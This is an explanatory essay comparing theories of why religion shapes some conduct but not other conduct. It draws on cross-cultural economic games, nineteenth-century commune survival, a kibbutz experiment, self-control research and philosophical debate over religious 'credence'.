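Latter-day Saints who go to church every week almost never smoke, but most Catholics who go to Mass every week have broken their church's ban on contraception. Teenagers who promise to wait until marriage to have sex behave much like equally religious teenagers who make no such promise. An explanation of religion's influence has to account for this variation as well as the average difference between believers and other people. Researchers disagree about whether the main influence is belief in God, the congregation, the believer's own self-control or the immediate situation.

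### A god who watches and punishes

Ara Norenzayan, a psychologist who helped run the original word-puzzle experiments, and several colleagues argue that people behave better when they believe a god is watching and will punish wrongdoing. Most people take more care in front of others because a bad reputation would hurt them, and someone who believes in an all-seeing god thinks they are always being watched.

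Norenzayan and colleagues also think such beliefs helped large societies develop. Villagers can watch one another, but city traders have to deal with strangers, and it is safer to lend to a stranger who fears hell. Other researchers dispute this history. *Gods are watching and so what?* (Bendixen, Lightner and colleagues, 2023) points out that people in small societies also commonly believe in supernatural punishment for immoral acts, so the belief may not have set large societies apart.

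Feeling watched and fearing punishment are different motives, and *The Influence of Divine Rewards and Punishments on Religious Prosociality* treats them as separate hypotheses. If fear of punishment drives conduct, belief in a strict god should improve it more than belief in a kind one. The review describes a 2011 study in which people who saw God as more forgiving tended to cheat more on a quiz. In an experiment, participants who read Qur'an passages about divine punishment reported more helpful intentions than those who read passages about mercy. Both results fit the prediction, though intentions are weak evidence of behavior.

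The best evidence comes from a project in which Benjamin Purzycki, Martin Lang and others had people in very different societies play the same games. *Moralizing gods, impartiality, and religious parochialism across 15 societies* (Lang, Purzycki and colleagues, 2019) reports the full results, which cover 2,228 people, including Hadza hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, Hindus in Mauritius and Buddhists in Siberia. In each place the researchers first interviewed about 20 people to identify a local god who watches and punishes. Participants then played alone in a room or tent, for stakes totaling about a day's wage.

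Some participants played the Random Allocation Game, the cup-and-die test of honesty. In one round, they divided 30 coins between themselves and a distant member of their religion, and in another, between a neighbor and the distant believer. Afterward, interviewers used four yes-or-no questions to score how much each player believed the god watches and punishes people.

Players with the highest score had 26% higher odds than those with the lowest of putting a coin in the distant believer's cup instead of their own. For example, a player who would otherwise have given the distant believer 13 of the 30 coins would give between 14 and 15, close to an honest result. When the choice was between the distant believer's cup and a neighbor's, the odds of choosing the distant believer's were 22% higher. In a dictator game with ten coins, players with the highest score gave the distant believer up to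 1.25 coins more at their own expense.

Belief that the god rewards people made no consistent difference, and neither did players' attitudes to the police. This suggests that fear of a punishing god, rather than general optimism or respect for authority, affects conduct. But the main analysis did not adjust for how often people worshipped together, and players who believed most firmly in punishment may also have been the most involved in their religious communities.

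Lang and colleagues tested for a causal effect by reminding some players of the punishing god with images, objects or a temple setting. In the games with distant believers, these players were no fairer than those who got no reminder. The researchers point out that players without a reminder were already dividing the coins almost equally. That is a reasonable explanation, but these games still provide no experimental support for the theory, and neither do the failed laboratory replications of the word puzzle.

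People who believe a god is watching should also be more careful about the things they think the god minds. Bendixen and colleagues tested this with data from the same project. Participants had listed what they thought angered the god, and the researchers calculated what share of each list was moral, meaning that it concerned harm or benefit to other people. This share did not reliably predict fairness. In a few places, people who listed only moral offenses were about five percentage points more likely to give a coin to the distant believer than people who listed none, but even there the estimates were consistent with little or no effect. A narrower measure, limited to offenses involving sharing and exchange, gave no clearer result.

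In these games, what people thought God objected to made little difference to their behavior. This is a serious problem for the idea that belief in a watching god explains why religion governs some conduct and not other conduct. A god who sees everything would see both contraceptive use and smoking, so the obvious explanation for believers treating them differently is that they think God objects to one more than the other. The weak effect may be partly due to the design of the games, since a player who believes that God hates murder may see no connection with rolling a two-colored die.

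### What strict congregations demand

Economists and anthropologists have a different explanation, based on the problem of free riders, people who enjoy what a group provides without doing their share. Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, treats a religion as a club whose value to each member depends on how much the others contribute. He argues that even rational members can benefit from odd prohibitions, because these drive away people who would contribute little.

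Suppose 100 people belong to a congregation that visits the sick and helps members who lose their jobs. Sixty of them give it ten hours a month and the other forty give one, so the average is 6.4 hours. The congregation then bans alcohol and requires plain dress, rules that each member would work two extra hours a month to avoid. The forty, who cared little about the congregation, leave. The average rises to ten hours, and the sixty are better off because the gain of 3.6 hours per member outweighs the two-hour burden of the rules.

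In this example, the congregation becomes more generous only because its least generous members leave, which is selection. Strict rules can also change the people who stay, because someone who can't drink with colleagues or dress like them has fewer ways to spend an evening outside the congregation. In later work, Iannaccone found that members of stricter denominations participated less in secular organizations and more in their own churches.

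The anthropologist Richard Sosis gives more importance to what other members can infer from a sacrifice. Anyone can claim to be loyal, but few people will fast for a month or pray several times a day for a religion they don't believe in, so members who do these things can trust each other more. In *Signaling, Solidarity, and the Sacred*, Sosis and Alcorta give the example of long-distance trade in Africa. According to the anthropologist Jean Ensminger, traders who converted to Islam began to pray daily, fast and abstain from alcohol, which earned them a reputation that let them trade and borrow more easily.

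A sacrifice can build this kind of trust only if other people see it. The theory therefore predicts that believers will follow rules more closely when others can see whether they comply, which fits the contrast between tobacco and contraception. It also predicts that religion will most benefit the people a believer depends on and least benefit outsiders.

### How long communes lasted

Hundreds of Americans founded communes in the nineteenth century, some based on a religion and others on a secular ideal such as socialism. Members shared the work and its proceeds, so every commune was vulnerable to people who took their share but did little work. If religion makes people cooperate, religious communes should have lasted longer than secular ones.

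Religious communes have tended to outlast secular ones. The sociologists Karen and Edward Stephan examined 143 communes in 1973 and found that 63% of the religious ones had survived for ten years, compared with 17% of the secular ones. Sosis later analyzed 200 communes and found that the odds of surviving any given year were about four times as high for a religious commune as for a secular one. The Stephans' figures fit this result. They match yearly closure rates of about 4.5% for religious communes and 16% for secular ones, which also make the odds of surviving a year about four times as high. But many of the same communes must appear in both studies, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

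Sosis and Bressler (2003), in *Cooperation and Commune Longevity*, tested whether communes that demand more sacrifice last longer. They searched historical accounts of 83 communes, 30 religious and 53 secular, for 22 kinds of demand on members, such as giving up coffee, meat, jewelry, photographs, sex, contact with outsiders or all personal belongings. Religious communes made seven such demands on average and secular communes three. Religious communes that demanded more lasted longer, but the number of demands made no clear difference among secular communes.

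Lasting longer could be the reason some religious communes had more rules. A commune that lasts for 80 years has time to add rules, and historians have more records in which to find them. If that were the whole explanation, long-lived secular communes should also appear to have had more rules. No such link was found, but this is weak evidence because few secular communes lasted long or demanded much, which would make a link hard to detect.

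If demanding rules helped only by driving away free riders, they should have worked in socialist communes too. Sosis and Alcorta accept that their theory needs something more, and draw on the anthropologist Roy Rappaport, who argued that making social rules sacred serves to "hide their arbitrariness in a cloak of seeming necessity". A socialist who has given up meat for the good of the commune can ask whether it is doing the commune any good, but a believer who thinks God forbids meat has no such test to apply. On this view, a demanding community needs members who believe, so the commune study is weaker evidence than it first seems that the congregation matters more than belief in God.

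### Prayer on the kibbutz

Ruffle and Sosis (2003), in *Does It Pay To Pray?*, compared religious and secular Israeli kibbutzim, communal settlements where members share resources such as food, electricity and cars. Two members of the same kibbutz, who never learned each other's identity, had access to an envelope containing 100 shekels, then about $25. Each decided how much to take. If their requests totaled more than 100 shekels, both got nothing. Otherwise, the researchers increased whatever was left by half and divided it equally between the two members.

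If neither person takes any money, each ends up with 75 shekels. If one takes 50 and the other takes none, the first gets 87.5 and the second 37.5. Restraint therefore benefits a person only if the other also shows it, much as with shared hot water on a kibbutz.

Members of religious kibbutzim took less than members of secular ones, after the researchers adjusted for other influences. Religious men took the least. They are obliged to pray together three times a day, for up to two hours in total, while religious women are not. These men took less the more often they attended synagogue, and those who did not attend daily took about as much as religious women.

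Men and women on a religious kibbutz presumably believe in the same God, so belief alone does not easily explain the difference between them. Sosis and Alcorta predicted a difference like this. They argue that private ritual should not increase cooperation within the group, because someone who prays alone communicates only with himself. However, nobody assigned the men to attend synagogue. Those who go every day may be more devout or more sociable than those who don't, and either trait could also make them take less money.

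The choices were anonymous, so the men can't have been protecting their reputations. If communal prayer did make them more cooperative, it must have built loyalty or trust that lasted after they left the synagogue and influenced them even when the congregation wasn't watching.

In *Maternal religiosity and social support to mothers*, Chvaja, Spake and colleagues (2025) looked for benefits of religious practice in family life by interviewing mothers around Pittsburgh about who had helped them in the past year. More religious mothers got help with housework more often from Christians, but no more often from people with no religion. How often they got emotional support was not clearly related to how religious they were.

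Chvaja and colleagues conclude that religious practice brings help mainly from people who share the religion. But more than four fifths of the people who helped with housework were husbands or close relatives, and only about 4% were unrelated to the mother, not counting hired help. A husband doesn't need to see his wife practice her religion to decide whether to help her with housework. Religious couples may instead divide the housework differently.

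### Practice in self-control

The psychologists Michael McCullough and Brian Willoughby argue that religion influences conduct through believers' own self-control. In their account, it gives people standards to check their conduct against and regular practice in restraint through prayer, fasting and worship. Someone who has learned to fast during Ramadan may find it easier to refuse a cigarette at other times of the year.

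This would explain why religion seems to reduce smoking and drinking more than it increases generosity to strangers. A smoker knows exactly when he has lapsed, but someone who is supposed to be generous has no clear standard and can nearly always believe he has given enough. The explanation also fits the Catholic case, because self-control helps only people who want to keep the rule, and most American Catholics think the church should allow birth control.

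Worship attendance is a harder case because the standard is clear, yet many people who stayed home last Sunday tell pollsters they went to church. If they believe their own answer, they see no lapse to correct. Religion may give people a goal without making them better at noticing whether they meet it.

Unlike the theories about God and the congregation, the self-control theory predicts that religious practice will help with tasks that have nothing to do with religion. Kevin Rounding and colleagues reported in 2012 that people who had read religious words drank more of an unpleasant mixture of juice and vinegar, and were more willing to wait a week for six dollars instead of taking five immediately. These experiments used the same kind of hidden reminder that later failed to make people generous, so they need the same caution. The idea that self-control works like a muscle also lost support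 in 2016, when 23 laboratories found almost no sign that using it for one task leaves people with less for the next. Training, such as years of fasting, could still strengthen self-control, but experiments with a brief word puzzle can't test that.

Studies that follow children for years could test the theory better if they measured self-control before the children were old enough to choose their own religion. Otherwise, patient people's tendency to stay religious would look like an effect of religious practice.

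### Religious ideas that come and go

The sociologist Mark Chaves, who warned against the religious congruence fallacy, thinks that people have many ideas and identities, and that the situation largely determines which of them affects what they do. He thinks it is a mistake to ask only why believers fail to act on their beliefs, because the cases where they do act on them also need explaining.

The title of his 2010 address, *Rain Dances in the Dry Season*, recalls the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that people ask a rain king for rain when the rainy season is due. If they thought he could reliably bring rain, they would ask in the dry months, when they need it most. They may be entirely serious about the ceremony, but they don't rely on it for water.

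If Chaves is right, religion should affect conduct most in places and at times that bring it to mind. The results from the Sunday charity auctions and from the shopkeepers who heard the call to prayer fit this prediction. The word puzzle results do not fit it, though the reminders in the puzzles may have been too faint to matter. The online experiments do not fit it either, because religious people gave more than others whether or not they were reminded of religion.

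Avoiding tobacco is also hard to explain in this way. A Latter-day Saint who never smokes keeps the rule at work, on holiday and when he isn't thinking about religion. Chaves could reply that the man no longer needs to think about religion to avoid smoking, since he has never acquired the habit and knows few people who smoke. That is plausible, but it shows the main limit of the idea, which gives researchers a reason not to expect consistency but doesn't predict which rules people will keep consistently.

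### Credence and belief

The philosopher Neil Van Leeuwen goes further than Chaves. He argues that many religious people do not believe their doctrines the way they believe that a bridge is closed. He calls their attitude "credence" and compares it to the make-believe of a child who serves her guests a mud pie but knows not to eat it.

In his account, a factual belief guides a person in every setting. Someone who believes the bridge is closed takes another route on Tuesday as well as on Sunday. People also revise factual beliefs in response to evidence, and rely on them even while pretending, as the child relies on knowing what mud is. Credences guide people mainly in religious settings, and people don't revise them in response to evidence in the same way. People can elaborate credences freely or take them from a special authority, such as a prophet, and feel that acting on them is part of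 being a good member of the group.

If Van Leeuwen is right, a man can say God sees everything and still falsify his expenses, because the idea of an all-seeing God was never among the beliefs that guide him at work.

Another philosopher, Neil Levy, replied in *Religious Beliefs Are Factual Beliefs* (2017) that factual beliefs also depend on context, especially when they are hard to think with. Many people who have studied physics, for instance, still expect a ball that shoots out of a curved tube to keep curving. They still believe what they learned, but an easier idea comes to mind first.

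A 1996 experiment by the psychologists Justin Barrett and Frank Keil shows something similar in religion. People who said that God can attend to everything at once heard stories about God answering prayers, but when they retold the stories, they often had God finish with one prayer before turning to the next. Levy can explain this by saying that their view of God's attention is an ordinary belief that is too difficult to use quickly. Van Leeuwen replied that Levy had misunderstood what the theory means by a factual belief, and that much research on religious thinking does not fit Levy's account.

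Levy's explanation works better for doctrines that are hard to keep in mind, such as the idea of a mind that attends to everything at once, than for simple ones, such as "God forbids stealing." If believers ignored simple doctrines outside religious settings as readily as difficult ones, that would support Van Leeuwen's explanation.

Believers who die for their religion seem to be evidence against his view, since nobody dies for something they are only pretending is true. Nazi Germany imprisoned thousands of Jehovah's Witnesses and offered many of them release if they signed a statement renouncing their faith, but most refused. The regime also executed more than 200 Witnesses for refusing military service. These people kept their commitment far from any place of worship, even when it meant imprisonment or death.

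Van Leeuwen answers that credences help define a group's identity and its sacred values, and that people will make extreme sacrifices for both. A soldier may die for his regiment without holding any unusual factual belief. This is a good reply because a willingness to die shows how much a commitment matters to someone, but not what kind of mental state it is.

Parents who refuse medical treatment for a sick child are a harder case. Seth Asser, a pediatrician, and Rita Swan, who campaigned against religious exemptions from child-neglect laws, examined the deaths between 1975 and 1995 of 172 American children whose parents had relied on religious healing. They judged that 140 of the children had conditions that more than 90% of patients survive with medical care. A parent who wants the child to live and prays instead of calling a doctor appears to treat God's healing as a fact about the world.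 But some parents may have feared their congregation more than they trusted the prayer. Their other decisions, such as whether they bought the child a coat for next winter, could help show whether they expected the child to recover.

Such parents are rare. Most believers who pray for a sick child also take the child to a hospital. This behavior is consistent with credence, but also with a factual belief that God works through doctors.

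### God or the neighbors

Some of these explanations are compatible. A congregation can teach its members to fear God, and that fear can help them practice restraint. All the explanations can account for why a devout Latter-day Saint doesn't smoke, so that case doesn't show which is right. Their predictions conflict about how believers act when they are alone, when nothing reminds them of religion, and when the person who would benefit belongs to another religion.

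The kibbutz experiment suggests that fear of the neighbors and loyalty to them are different influences, though research on congregations often treats them as one. A game in which players can cheat could separate the effects of both from the effect of belief in a watching god. The table shows whether each influence alone should make a religious player more honest, assuming that the player's god cares about outsiders and the neighbors disapprove of cheating outsiders.

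| Situation | Watching god | Watching neighbors | Loyalty to fellow believers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, and a fellow believer would benefit | Yes | No | Yes |
| Alone, and an outsider would benefit | Yes | No | No |
| Neighbors present, and an outsider would benefit | Yes | Yes | No |

The middle row best separates the influence of belief in God from that of the neighbors, and Lang and colleagues provide some evidence on it. When players could privately cheat a member of another religion, those who believed most strongly in a punishing god were not reliably fairer. The researchers take this as a sign that belief in such gods mainly protects fellow believers. But only 261 people took part in that comparison, and the margin of error runs from 21% lower odds to 49% higher. That range includes the 26% increase found for distant fellow believers, so the effect could be just as large for outsiders.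 In the dictator game, belief in a punishing god was associated with 1.23 more coins for outsiders and 1.25 more for distant fellow believers, although the result for outsiders depended on which adjustments the researchers made.

The study of more than 70 countries described in *The Influence of Divine Rewards and Punishments on Religious Prosociality* found that religion went with good conduct most strongly where neither the law nor society enforced religious morals. This suggests that pressure from neighbors is not the main reason for the link, because such pressure should make it strongest where the community enforces those morals. But where religion is optional, people with little interest in it can leave, so those who still call themselves religious will be a more committed group.

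The natural experiments suggest that the congregation influences conduct more than belief does. After the Catholic abuse scandals, attendance and giving fell, while belief seems to have changed little. But giving to charity differs from dividing coins in a tent, because a parish asks its members for money and often knows who gave, while nobody asks a player to be honest about a die roll. Fear of God could therefore matter more for secret cheating, and the congregation more for charity.

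Researchers could test whether belief in a watching god or belonging to a congregation has more influence on conduct by studying people who have had one without the other. Teresa, for example, believed in God at twenty-five but never went to church, and at forty-five she went most Sundays without believing. If belief in a watching god is the main influence, she should have been more honest at twenty-five than at forty-five when alone with someone else's money. If the congregation matters more, the opposite should be true.

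People like the two Teresas may differ in other ways, so a better study would follow believers who move for work to a town where nobody shares their religion. Researchers would test their honesty in private before and after the move, with enough money at stake to tempt them and an outsider as the possible victim. If the movers' belief stayed the same but they began to cheat more than similar people who had stayed, their old congregation had probably been keeping them honest.
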